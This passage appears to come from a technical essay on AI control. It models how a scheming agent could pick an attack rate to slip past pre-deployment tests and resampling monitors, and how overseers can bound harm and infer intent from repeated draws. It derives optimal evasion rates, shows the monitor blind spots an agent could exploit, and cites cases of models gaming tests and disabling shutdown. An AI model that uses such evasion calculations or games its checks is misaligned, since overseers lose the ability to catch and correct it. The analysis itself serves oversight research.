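A bet shows why the belief rule has to match the decision theory. Each time Beauty wakes, she can accept a bet that pays her a prize if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. She loses the $1 twice if the coin landed tails, so always accepting makes money on average only if the prize is above $2. The table gives the prize at which she starts to accept.

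| Decision theory | Halving beliefs | Thirding beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $1 | $2 |
| Evidential | $2 | $4 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halver both bet correctly. A causal halver ignores the second loss and accepts bad bets. With the $1.10 prize that Piccione and Rubinstein used, she loses an average of 45 cents per run. An evidential thirder counts the second loss twice, once in her beliefs and once in her decision, so she refuses good bets. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, found that under causal decision theory a thirder earns the most in problems whose payoffs add up across wakings, while a halver sometimes earns less.

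The driver who revised his exit probability to 2/3 made an error like the evidential thirder's. He used thirding beliefs but assumed that his present choice also determined what he would do at the later exit. He therefore counted a change at the second exit twice, once as his present action and once as his future one.

### Which attack rates are stable

Both pairings turn into a test of an attack rate. The rate is an equilibrium if the agent, expecting to follow it, would not want to depart from it when it faces a decision. For the agent that gains nothing from harmless work, the advance payoff is

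(1 − p)^N × p.

When N = 2, the best plan is p = 1/3. Out of every 19 decisions the agent faces, on average 9 are the first test, 6 are the second test and 4 are real use. A causal agent with thirding beliefs compares the value of one attack with that of one harmless action. The attack succeeds only in real use, so it is worth 4/19. A harmless action at the first test leads to a successful attack if the agent then passes the second test and attacks in real use, which has probability 2/9. At the second test, the probability is 1/3, and in real use a harmless action is worth nothing. Its total value is (9 × 2/9 + 6 × 1/3)/19, which is also 4/19. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two actions, so the plan is stable.

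With N tests and an attack rate of p, the value of a single attack is proportional to (1 − p)^N, and that of a single harmless action to N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1). The two are equal at p = 1/(N + 1). With two or more tests, they are also equal at p = 1, where both are zero. If all the agent's other draws are attacks, one harmless action gets it past at most one test, and it fails the rest. A causal agent gains nothing by changing that one action, so it could keep attacking every time even though it is always rejected. With only one test, p = 1 isn't stable, because one harmless action would get the agent through to real use.

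An evidential agent with double-halving beliefs would lower its rate from p = 1. It assumes that a new rate applies to all its draws, and it is certain to face the decision at least once, so it calculates its expected payoff with the same expression it would have used in advance. Any rate strictly between 0 and 1 gives a higher payoff than p = 1. The only rate it accepts is 1/(N + 1).

The evidential rule doesn't always single out the best plan, however. Suppose that the overseer tests the agent on database work and on email, and rejects it if it attacks in either. If the agent always attacks in both, then behaving well in only one still gets it rejected for attacking in the other. Even an evidential agent sees no gain, because it changes its behaviour at only one information set at a time. Tewolde and colleagues describe the general pattern, which goes back to work by Oesterheld and Conitzer.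 Every best plan is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither statement holds in reverse.

These results assume that the overseer's testing rule is fixed. If the overseer also responds to the agent, the two are playing a game, and a game with imperfect recall may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend the complexity analysis of causal and evidential equilibria to games with several players.

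### What training can find

Training can lead an agent to a causal equilibrium even if the agent never reasons about its situation. Many training methods follow a gradient. They estimate the slope for each action, which is how fast the average reward would change as the action became more likely, and then adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the reward. Tewolde and colleagues show that this slope equals the average number of times the agent visits the information set, multiplied by the value that a causal thirder would give to taking the action once. The causal equilibria are therefore exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. No small adjustment at such a point improves the reward to first order, so a gradient method that reaches one stays there.

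Some of these points are not maxima. In the testing problem with two or more tests, the slope is zero at p = 1, although the payoff there is at its minimum. Anywhere between 1/(N + 1) and 1, following the slope lowers the rate towards the best plan, so training could remain at p = 1 only by starting there. Training that starts near p = 1 could still take a very long time to move away. With nine tests and an attack rate of 0.9, the agent passes all the tests once in a billion attempts, so the episodes sampled for training would almost never include a reward. An agent that starts with an attack rate of 0.01 is rewarded far more often, because it passes all the tests and attacks in nearly one episode in a hundred. The rate that training reaches in practice may therefore depend on where it started.

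Whether an agent can arrive at this rate also depends on how it is trained. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that population-based methods always work with a distribution over whole deterministic policies, while policy gradient methods never do and instead adjust the probabilities inside a single policy. In the testing problem, every mixture of fixed plans earns zero, so only adjusting the probability within one policy can reach 1/(N + 1).

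The same work describes a network without memory, trained on a partially observable task, as an agent with imperfect recall. In a small example, a policy that cannot observe the state earns 0.5 less than one that can, and optimisation cannot close the gap.

An agent that has only one attack rate to choose can find the best plan with a line of algebra. Finding the best plan is NP-hard for imperfect-recall problems in general, which means that a fast method for all of them would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-hard for game trees only three moves deep with a single information set, if the agent has enough actions to choose from. Approximating the best payoff is also hard in general. Gradient methods can find an approximate causal equilibrium in reasonable time, though extreme precision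 is believed to be hard.

### The 2026 benchmark

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues built a benchmark of 61 problems to see how much this matters outside the worst case. Some are tests of an agent in simulation before deployment, like those in the previous section. In others, which are motivated by privacy, an agent searches a network of people for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone it found unsuitable. This is like playing Battleship without remembering the misses. The rest are random trees, included to guard against cherry-picking. The largest trees have more than 20 million nodes.

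The comparison included Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, and several gradient-based methods that aim only for a causal equilibrium. The gradient-based methods included ordinary gradient descent, an adaptive variant called AMSGrad, and a family called regret matching, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better than the agent's past behaviour. Each gradient-based method started from 12 random strategies per problem and usually had four hours. Gradient descent and AMSGrad also had an advantage because only the results from their best settings were reported.

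Gurobi finished on 28 percent of the problems, gradient descent on 72 percent, RM+ (a version of regret matching) on 90 percent, and AMSGrad on 98 percent. The regret matching methods found the best payoff of any algorithm on 70 to 74 percent of the problems, compared with 61 percent for AMSGrad and 44 percent for gradient descent. They were also often much faster. On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, RM+ took seven minutes to reach the same payoff that gradient descent reached in 45.

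The simulation problems were relatively easy. In all eight listed in the main results, every gradient-based method reached the same payoff, and in the three where Gurobi finished, that payoff was the best possible. An overseer therefore gets little protection from the hardness results in testing problems of this kind. Hardness is still a real risk for the agent in other problems, since Tewolde and colleagues also constructed examples where gradient descent and regret matching settle on a causal equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

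These algorithms had a large advantage over an agent in training because they had the complete tree and could calculate every slope exactly. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train an AI agent by reward, has to estimate slopes from sampled episodes. Tewolde and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, and there is still little direct evidence on what it finds in problems with absentmindedness.

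### Would a frontier model get there?

No public evidence suggests that developers train frontier models on games like these, and ordinary training does little to favor an attack rate p between 0 and 1. Developers typically score each sampled response separately. If a response's reward does not depend on what the model did in other draws from the same context, the average reward is linear in p. Training then pushes p towards 0 if harmful responses score worse, and towards 1 if they score better, for example because a forbidden shortcut raises the score and the checks usually miss it. An intermediate rate is best only if several draws from the same context jointly determine one reward, as when one failed test leads to rejection.

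A model could still reach such a rate by reasoning. It would have to know or guess how many tests it faces, how well the overseer recognises harm, and how much it values harmless work. It would then need to make its own sampling produce attacks at the chosen rate. A mistake in any of these would leave it with a lower payoff than the theory allows. A model that learned to act on a hidden goal in another setting might carry over an attack rate suited to that setting, not this one.

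The overseer can limit the harm without knowing the agent's goals or how it arrived at its attack rate. If the overseer recognises every attack in a test and the draws are independent, an agent with any fixed attack rate has at most a 3.9 percent chance of passing nine tests and then attacking on its first real use.

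## What extra draws at a single step change

Testing an agent before deployment can give it trials that it can't tell apart. An overseer can get a similar effect during real work by drawing several actions at one step, because the agent doesn't know which of them will run. How much this helps depends on whether the overseer responds to a harmful-looking draw by discarding it and running another, or by halting the agent.

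Two simple models, worked out from first principles and not meant to describe any deployed system, show how different these responses are. Both cover a single step, keep p, r and f the same for every draw, and assume that the monitor's errors on different draws are independent. In real monitors these errors are often correlated, which can undo most of the benefit of extra draws.

### Replacing a flagged action

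Suppose that the monitor checks one draw before it runs. If the monitor flags it, the software discards the action and runs a fresh draw that nobody checks. The monitor may miss a harmful first draw, which happens with probability p(1 − r). It may also flag the first draw, rightly or wrongly, and the replacement may turn out to be harmful. The probability that a harmful action runs is therefore

p(1 − r) + [pr + (1 − p)f] × p.

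The bracket is the probability of a flag, which is either correct (pr) or a false alarm ((1 − p)f).

Without a monitor, a harmful action would run with probability p. Dividing the expression by p and rearranging shows that replacement prevents a fraction (1 − p)(r − f) of these attacks. If r is 0.8 and f is 0.01, that is about 75 percent at p = 0.05, 40 percent at p = 0.5 and none at p = 1.

The factor r − f measures how well the monitor distinguishes harmful draws from harmless ones. A monitor that flagged both equally often would only swap one random draw for another. The factor 1 − p is the chance that the replacement is harmless. If an agent attacks 5 percent of the time, its replacements are harmless 95 percent of the time. If an agent always attacks, a harmful action runs every time, even though the monitor flags 80 percent of the first draws, because every replacement is also an attack.

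Replacement therefore suits an honest model that makes occasional harmful mistakes, but it gives no guarantee against a scheming one. The probability of harm rises with p all the way to 1, so an agent that only wants an attack to run does best by attacking on every draw. This would fill its logs with flags, but under this rule a flag only triggers another draw.

The overseer can limit the damage by also checking the replacement and halting the agent if the monitor flags both draws. With r = 0.8, an agent that always attacks then succeeds 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if the overseer halts it at the first flag. But allowing a second draw makes the overseer less likely to halt an honest agent by mistake. When f is 0.01, a single false alarm occurs once in 100 checks, while two in a row occur once in 10,000.

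### Replacing until something passes

Another option is to keep drawing until the monitor passes an action. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for a similar process, in which a model produces many candidate answers, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits an accepted answer. More candidates raise the chance that the checker accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct, so success levels off at the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct). *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already described this ceiling for any checker that passes some wrong answers.

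For an agent's actions, the equivalent ceiling is the share of passed draws that are harmless. If the overseer draws until something passes, the action that runs is harmful with probability

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With the same monitor, this is about 1 percent at p = 0.05 and 17 percent at p = 0.5, both lower than with a single unchecked replacement. At p = 1 it is still 100 percent, because the agent needs five draws on average to get an attack past the monitor and the rule doesn't limit the number of draws.

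A draw that passes only after a long run of flags is also more likely to be harmful. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where answers that passed a checker only after many failed attempts were more often false passes. Suppose that one agent in 100 always attacks and the rest produce a harmful draw 1 percent of the time. An action that passes on the first draw is harmful about 0.4 percent of the time. This rises to about 9 percent after one flag and about 80 percent after two, because by then the overseer is probably dealing with the agent that always attacks. An overseer who uses replacement should therefore allow very few attempts before calling in a person.

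### Halting the agent

Now suppose that the overseer takes k draws at the step, has the monitor check all of them, and halts the agent if it recognises any as harmful. Otherwise the software runs one of the draws, chosen at random. Undetected harm requires the monitor to miss a harmful action in the draw that runs and to recognise nothing in the other k − 1 draws. The probability is

p(1 − r)(1 − rp)^(k−1).

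This slightly overstates the danger, because it ignores false alarms on the agent's harmless draws, which would sometimes halt it too.

A higher p makes the executed draw more likely to be harmful, but it also makes every other draw more likely to expose the agent. The two effects balance at p = 1/(kr). If kr is below 1, the agent does best at p = 1. The rate 1/(kr) matches the best p in the testing problem with an imperfect overseer, 1/(r(N + 1)), with the k − 1 draws that don't run taking the place of the N tests. Here the overseer also checks the real action before it runs, which adds the factor 1 − r.

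The table shows results for a monitor that recognises half of all harmful draws. The last column is for an honest agent that never produces a harmful draw, when the monitor's false alarm rate is 1 percent.

| Draws (k) | Agent's best attack rate | Chance of undetected harm | Chance of halting this agent | Chance of halting an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.25 | 75% | 2.0% |
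| 5 | 40% | 0.082 | 67% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.039 | 65% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.019 | 64% | 18.2% |

Beyond the first few, doubling the number of draws roughly halves the agent's best result. As with tests before deployment, the chance of catching the agent hardly changes, because it attacks less often when there are more draws.

An agent that chooses any other attack rate does less undetected harm. With five draws, an agent that always attacks succeeds only 3 percent of the time, because the monitor has to miss all five attacks. One that attacks 5 percent of the time succeeds about 2 percent of the time. The overseer should plan for the peak of 8.2 percent, because no agent can exceed it, whatever the agent wants and whether or not it knows k. This limit applies to one step, and total harm over many episodes also depends on how often such steps arise.

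A better monitor can lower the agent's chance of success as much as many extra draws would. When the agent attacks at its best rate, that chance is proportional to (1 − r)/r, the odds that the monitor misses a harmful draw. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent's best chance of success with five draws falls from 0.082 to 0.020. With the weaker monitor, the overseer would need about 19 draws to match that. If the monitor is weak enough, the agent does best by attacking 100 percent of the time. At r = 0.1 with five draws, it then succeeds 59 percent of the time.

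Replacement and halting lead to such different attack rates because their formulas curve differently. Tewolde and colleagues show that the payoff in any such decision problem is a polynomial in the agent's fixed probabilities, whose degree is at most the number of decisions the agent may have to make. Under replacement the agent decides at most twice, and the chance of harm is a quadratic that curves upwards, so its maximum is at p = 1. Under halting the polynomial has degree k, and each extra draw moves the maximum closer to p = 0.

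The overseer could also run the draw that looks safest instead of a random one. Whether this helps depends on how well the monitor can rank the draws it finds least suspicious. Iyengar's results on choosing answers show how much this can vary. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, submitting the answer with the highest combined score from a set of checkers gave 86 to 93 percent success, compared with about 81 percent for answers that AI judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same method reached only about 43 percent, worse than a single call to a judge. A scheming agent would benefit from this rule if its attacks looked more ordinary than its honest work.

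### What false alarms cost

Each extra draw is another chance for a false alarm, so the probability of halting an honest agent at a given step is 1 − (1 − f)^k, which is 4.9 percent when f is 1 percent and k is 5. If the overseer took five draws at all 200 steps of the payroll task, it would almost certainly halt an honest agent before the end.

These figures assume that false alarms are independent. If the monitor wrongly flags a harmless command in one draw, it will probably flag the same command in the other draws. False alarms then cluster at the same steps, so for the same average f, the chance of a halt at one step is closer to 1 percent than to 4.9 percent. But an overseer wants extra draws at the steps where honest work already looks odd. A harmless copy of the salary table may resemble theft every time the model proposes it, so f is likely to be higher at such a step than the average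 over all steps.

A monitor can do more harm by rejecting good work than it prevents by catching bad work. In one of Iyengar's experiments on software repair, an agent had one attempt at each problem, and its repair counted only if an AI checker approved it. The checker lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent because it rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

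Passing each alarm to a person doesn't make false alarms harmless, because people who see constant requests stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study in which testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check caught 89 percent overall. If people make the final decision, frequent false alarms may therefore lower r as well as waste time.

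The overseer can reduce false alarms by halting the agent only after two flags. If the monitor flags exactly one of five draws, the overseer discards that draw and runs one of the others. At f = 1 percent, this lowers the chance of halting an honest agent from 4.9 percent to 0.1 percent. However, at r = 0.5 a scheming agent's best result rises from 0.082 to 0.23, which it gets by attacking about 69 percent of the time. More draws reverse most of that increase. With ten draws and the same two-flag rule, the agent's best result is 0.097, and the chance of halting an honest agent is 0.4 percent. The overseer can therefore use extra computing to have fewer false alarms while limiting attacks almost as well, provided that the errors are independent.

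### Computing cost and delay

Before generating an action, a language model processes its whole context and stores intermediate results in a cache, which it uses to generate each new token. Draws from the same context can share this processing, but each draw must generate its own tokens.

*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from software agents that proposed 16 actions at every step. The server's cache already held 98.9 percent of the shared context. The server generated the 16 draws together, so a step took only about twice as long as with one draw, but the number of generated tokens still rose about sixteenfold.

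Those tokens take more energy to generate when the context is long. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, modelled the energy that typical agent requests use, with contexts of about 68,000 tokens. Reusing the cache removed 93 percent of the energy used to read the context. It did not reduce the energy used to consult the cache for each new token, which made up 86 percent of what remained. Even with caching, an agent request used 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one. A draw late in a long episode therefore uses more energy than an equally short one near the start. The monitor also uses energy to read each draw.

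Taking extra draws at every step wastes most of them. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, had agents draw several actions at each step of web tasks and take the most popular. Tokens per task, counting the context again for each draw, rose from 96,000 with one draw to 460,000 with five and 1.8 million with 20. The success rate rose from 38.8 percent with one draw to 42.4 percent with five, but only to 43.0 percent with 20. On a benchmark with longer tasks, it fell as draws were added. Many steps, such as filling in a form, had an obvious right action, so more draws could hardly change the decision. Lee and colleagues got better results with fewer tokens by using an extra model call to choose between the draws only when they disagreed. When the call was also used on draws that agreed, it sometimes overruled a correct choice.

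An overseer has similar reasons to resample only suspicious steps. Drawing five actions at each of the payroll task's 200 steps takes 1,000 draws. If only three steps look suspicious, and the overseer draws five actions at those and one at every other step, the total is 212. The chance of halting an honest agent during the task also falls, from near certainty to about 14 percent.

This saving weakens the protection, because extra draws cannot stop an attack that never triggers them. Suppose the monitor catches half of all harmful draws outright, flags another 40 percent as suspicious enough for four more draws, and lets the remaining 10 percent run at once. The agent's highest success rate is then 12.5 percent instead of 8.2, which it reaches by attacking on every draw. Even with unlimited draws at suspicious steps, it would succeed 10 percent of the time. The overseer should therefore set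 the threshold for extra draws much lower than the threshold for halting the agent.

### When the monitor misses a whole kind of attack

Two very different monitors can have the same average recognition rate of 0.5. One has an even chance of recognising any harmful draw. The other always recognises half of the possible kinds of attack and never recognises the rest. They perform equally well with a single draw, but very differently with extra draws.

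The draws at one step come from the same context, so harmful ones will often be of the same kind. In the payroll example, they might all copy the salary table. If the monitor can't detect that kind of attack, it will miss all of them. Suppose the monitor always catches half of the attacks an agent might try and always misses the other half. An agent that always attacks, and is equally likely to try either sort, succeeds 50 percent of the time, whether k is 1, 5 or 1,000. With ten draws, the stopping formula would put the agent's best success rate at 3.9 percent. If the agent could tell which kinds of attack the monitor misses, it would succeed every time.

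A smaller blind spot also helps the agent a lot. If the monitor recognises no harmful draws at one step in ten and five in nine at the other steps, r still averages 0.5. With ten draws, the agent's best result is 10 percent, more than twice the value the formula gives, and further draws barely reduce it.

The mathematics of this problem comes from research on backup software. Engineers hoped that several separately written programs would rarely fail together, so a majority vote among them would be very reliable. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that two such programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs tend to fail together on the hard ones.

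The same algebra applies to two harmful draws of one kind. Let m be the probability that the monitor misses a draw of that kind, where m varies by kind. The chance that it misses both draws is the average of m², which equals the square of the average m plus the variance of m. If m is always 0.5, the variance is zero and the monitor misses both draws 25 percent of the time. If m is 0 for half the kinds and 1 for the rest, the variance is 0.25 and the monitor misses both draws 50 percent of the time, as often as it misses a single draw. The two misses are independent only if the monitor is equally good at catching every kind of attack, which would be hard for any monitor to achieve.

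Averages mislead in the same way when models solve problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solved mathematics problems in 27 percent of its attempts. With ten attempts at each problem, it solved 61 percent of them, rather than the 96 percent expected if every problem were equally hard, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Over a million tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed. Ron, Baudry and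 Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. At least two programs failed on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A monitor may similarly have blind spots where its instructions don't make clear what counts as harm.

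AI judges share blind spots too. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, nine calls cut that share by a quarter. Repeated checks are useful when a monitor's mistakes are mostly random, but they make an error more likely when most checks make the same mistake.

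The recognition rate also depends on the agent. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models on programming problems, more capable models produced wrong programs that passed the tests more often. The rate ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. If a monitor gives a score, adjusting its threshold for each agent can correct much of this, at least on the mathematics problems where Iyengar tried it. An overseer who measures r on one model and then deploys a stronger one may be relying on a value that is much too high, and more draws would not reveal the error.

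A second monitor can help where more draws from the agent cannot, but only if it misses different attacks. If it recognised half of the attack kinds that the existing monitor misses, undetected harm in the example would fall from 50 to 25 percent. But another language model may still miss the same attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in rough numerical estimates, repeated draws from one model varied almost independently around its average answer to each question. That average was often wrong, and different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

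Redundancy can still help when errors are shared. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and about two thirds of the groups never failed. The programs came from different models, agent software and programming languages. An overseer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from a second monitor of a different design than from a sixth draw checked by the same monitor.

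## What repeated draws prove about intent

Suppose the overseer takes ten new draws at step 120 of the payroll task, and in three of them the agent copies the salary table to a server outside the company. A person reads all ten closely, so the monitor's errors no longer matter. The agent may be scheming, or it may be an honest model that has misunderstood where the backup should go. To weigh these explanations, the overseer has to estimate how often each kind of model would produce such draws.

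### Weighing harmful draws

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed draws if the agent is scheming, divided by their probability if it is honest. A ratio above 1 favours scheming, and a ratio below 1 favours honesty. Let e be the error rate of an honest model in this context, meaning the probability that one of its draws is harmful. If h of k draws are harmful, the ratio is

(p/e)^h × ((1 − p)/(1 − e))^(k−h).

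Suppose a schemer has an attack rate of 20 percent and an honest model has an error rate of 0.1 percent. Each harmful draw multiplies the likelihood ratio of scheming to honesty by 200, so three of them multiply it by 8 million. Each harmless draw multiplies it by about 0.8, so three harmful and seven harmless draws together favour scheming by about 1.7 million to 1.

Now suppose the instructions at this step are confusing, so honest models take the harmful action by mistake in 10 percent of draws. Each harmful draw then only doubles the ratio, and the same ten draws favour scheming by about 3.5 to 1.

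The overseer multiplies the ratio by the odds of scheming before the draws, then converts the result to a probability. If one agent in 1,000 is a schemer and e is 0.1 percent, the odds afterwards are about 1,700 to 1 in favour of scheming. If e is 10 percent, the probability is still only about 0.35 percent.

The overseer usually doesn't know p either, but that matters much less. The attack rate that best fits the draws is 30 percent, and with e at 10 percent, even that rate gives a ratio of only 4.6. If every attack rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the ratio is about 1.6 with e at 10 percent and about 760,000 with e at 0.1 percent.

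Even a small doubt about e greatly reduces the ratio. Suppose the overseer is 99 percent sure that e is 0.1 percent here, but sees a 1 percent chance that the context is confusing and e is 10 percent. The ratio drops from 1.7 million to about 350. An honest model almost never produces three harmful draws in ten unless something has confused it, so nearly all of the probability that an honest model would produce this result comes from that 1 percent chance.

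### Estimating the error rate in this context

An error rate from ordinary tasks is a poor guide to a step that looked odd enough to flag. The overseer can give the same context to a comparison model that it has separate reasons to consider honest, though it may need more draws from this model than from the suspect. After 30 harmless draws from the comparison model, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on e is still 9.5 percent, and the suspect's three harmful draws might favour scheming by only 4 to 1. After 300 harmless draws, the limit falls to about 1 percent, and the ratio is at least 1,800 to 1.

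The comparison model also has to make the mistakes that an honest version of the suspect would make. A weaker model might get confused more easily or never think of the harmful action.

Whether a model's behaviour looks abnormal can depend on which model it is compared with. Anthropic gave nine of its models the same decision points from its incident transcripts and recorded whether they went ahead. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to its harmful plan, it went ahead in about 77 percent of draws. Several other models did so in a third to almost half of theirs, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5 looks like an outlier. But in the internal research model's transcript, both that model and Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the older Opus 4.6 did so only about 15 percent of the time. An overseer would find the research model's behaviour normal if they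 trusted Opus 5, but alarming if they trusted Opus 4.6. Nobody has established that any of these models is honest, and most of them were continuing another model's work, which may have affected what they did.

Another way to estimate e is to rewrite any instructions that might confuse an honest model and draw again from the suspect model. If the harmful draws disappear once the instructions are clear, e was probably high. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on how to investigate such behaviour, lists ten alarming cases for which researchers found benign explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when told not to. They stopped disabling it once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

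The rewritten context should not hint at closer supervision, because that would also give a scheming model a reason to behave. Another of the ten cases has this weakness. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, had been copying known answers into a program meant to solve problems in general. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the copying to poor judgement, but a model trying to avoid detection might also have stopped.

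### What clean draws prove

Ten clean draws are weak evidence against a rare attack. If a schemer attacks in 1 percent of draws and an honest model errs in 0.1 percent, ten clean draws have a likelihood ratio of about 0.91 for scheming over honesty. An overseer who started at even odds would still put the probability of scheming at 48 percent. At these rates, a single harmful draw multiplies the odds of scheming by ten, and about 250 clean draws are needed to cancel it. Ten clean draws are stronger evidence against a frequent attacker, favouring honesty by about 9 to 1 if the schemer attacks in 20 percent of draws.

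If the attack rate is p, the chance of seeing at least one harmful draw in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3/p draws, which is 300 at an attack rate of 1 percent and 3,000 at 0.1 percent. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful draws, the overseer needs twice as many draws in total.

Developers may want to use a clean record as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. The coding-assistant example from Kovařík and colleagues is the simplest version of this argument. If a misaligned assistant would attack in a fixed 1 percent of tasks and an aligned one never would, 1,000 clean tests almost rule out misalignment.

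The argument fails against an agent that adjusts its rate to the number of tests, attacking at 1/(N + 1). A clean record then never lowers the likelihood ratio below about 0.37, however many tests the company runs. Honest mistakes weaken the argument further, because repeated draws can't distinguish two models that produce harmful actions at the same rate. An aligned assistant that errs in 0.1 percent of tasks passes 1,000 tests about as often as the strategic agent does, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1 and the clean record is no evidence either way.

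A clean record is evidence that an agent's rate of harmful actions is low. An agent that acts harmfully in more than 0.1 percent of draws in a given context has less than a 5 percent chance of producing no harmful actions in 3,000 draws there. This holds whatever the agent wants and however it arrived at its rate. The overseer can conclude that the agent is rarely harmful in that context, but not that it is honest.

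### Two ways to miscount

Overseers take extra draws because an earlier one looked harmful, so including that earlier draw in the count can bias the result towards scheming. Suppose nine further draws are all harmless, with p at 20 percent and e at 0.1 percent. The nine new draws alone favour honesty by about 7 to 1, but adding the earlier draw, to make one harmful draw in ten, favours scheming by 27 to 1.

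Only the new draws belong in the ratio, because every resampled step has a suspicious trigger, whether or not the agent is honest. An honest model that errs on 0.1 percent of steps would produce about 200 harmful draws in 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. A trigger does affect the overseer's starting odds, but calculating by how much requires also counting all the steps that raised no alarm.

Triggers also lead the overseer to the contexts where honest models err most. Suppose that one step in 100 is confusing, and that e is 10 percent at those steps and 0.1 percent at all others. About half of an honest model's harmful draws then come from confusing steps, so the chance that an honest model is in a confusing context rises from 1 percent to about 50 percent after a trigger. Three harmful draws in ten new ones then favour scheming by about 7 to 1, compared with 350 to 1 at a step picked at random.

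Anthropic advises similar caution about the frequencies it reports from searches for bad behaviour, because those searches deliberately look for failures and often find scenarios with details tailored to the models under test.

Treating draws from one context as separate episodes is also a mistake. The draws are independent given the context, as the likelihood ratio formula requires, but they share whatever is peculiar to that context. If ρ is the correlation between two draws from the same context, n draws with m from each context provide about as much evidence about the agent's general behaviour as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent draws. At ρ = 0.5, 100 draws from a single context are equivalent to about two independent draws, while five draws from each of 20 contexts are equivalent to about 33.

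Anthropic had this problem when it questioned Mythos 5 at many points in the model's transcript. It noted that more samples from the same points would add little precision because the answers were highly correlated.

A similar question is how long the internal research model would have kept attacking. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of re-runs, each up to ten actions long. If every further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within ten stretches about 43 percent of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

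### Recurrence and motive

A high rate of harmful draws shows that a behaviour is stable, but not why it happens. An honest model may misread an instruction in every draw, while a scheming model that expects to be checked has a reason to attack rarely.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on coding tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the correct solution. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes and Kimi K3 in 83 of 120, both by rewriting the solution so that the faulty test would pass. In a search task, Gemini added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the test, kept a correct method for everything else, and reported that all tests passed. Gemini did not explain the conflict in any episode, while Kimi explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes and asked the team to correct the test. A count of harmful draws would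 not show this difference in openness, which is much better evidence about intent than the difference between 100 and 69 percent.

The likelihood ratio also compares only two of the possible explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines an action as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway. A reckless or lazy model can be misaligned in this sense without a hidden goal. If such a model would produce three harmful draws in ten as often as a schemer would, the draws can rule out an honest mistake but cannot distinguish recklessness from scheming.

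*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public sources for real incidents, tells its classifier to assume an ordinary error whenever the cause is uncertain. It also predicts that this assumption will become less plausible for some behaviours as models get better at following complex instructions. In the likelihood ratio, e would then fall, and the same harmful draws would be stronger evidence of intent.

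### Resampling the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may not reveal its motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on scheming for often assuming that this text shows what a model believes or prefers. It cites experiments in which models relied on a hint but mentioned doing so only 20 to 30 percent of the time.

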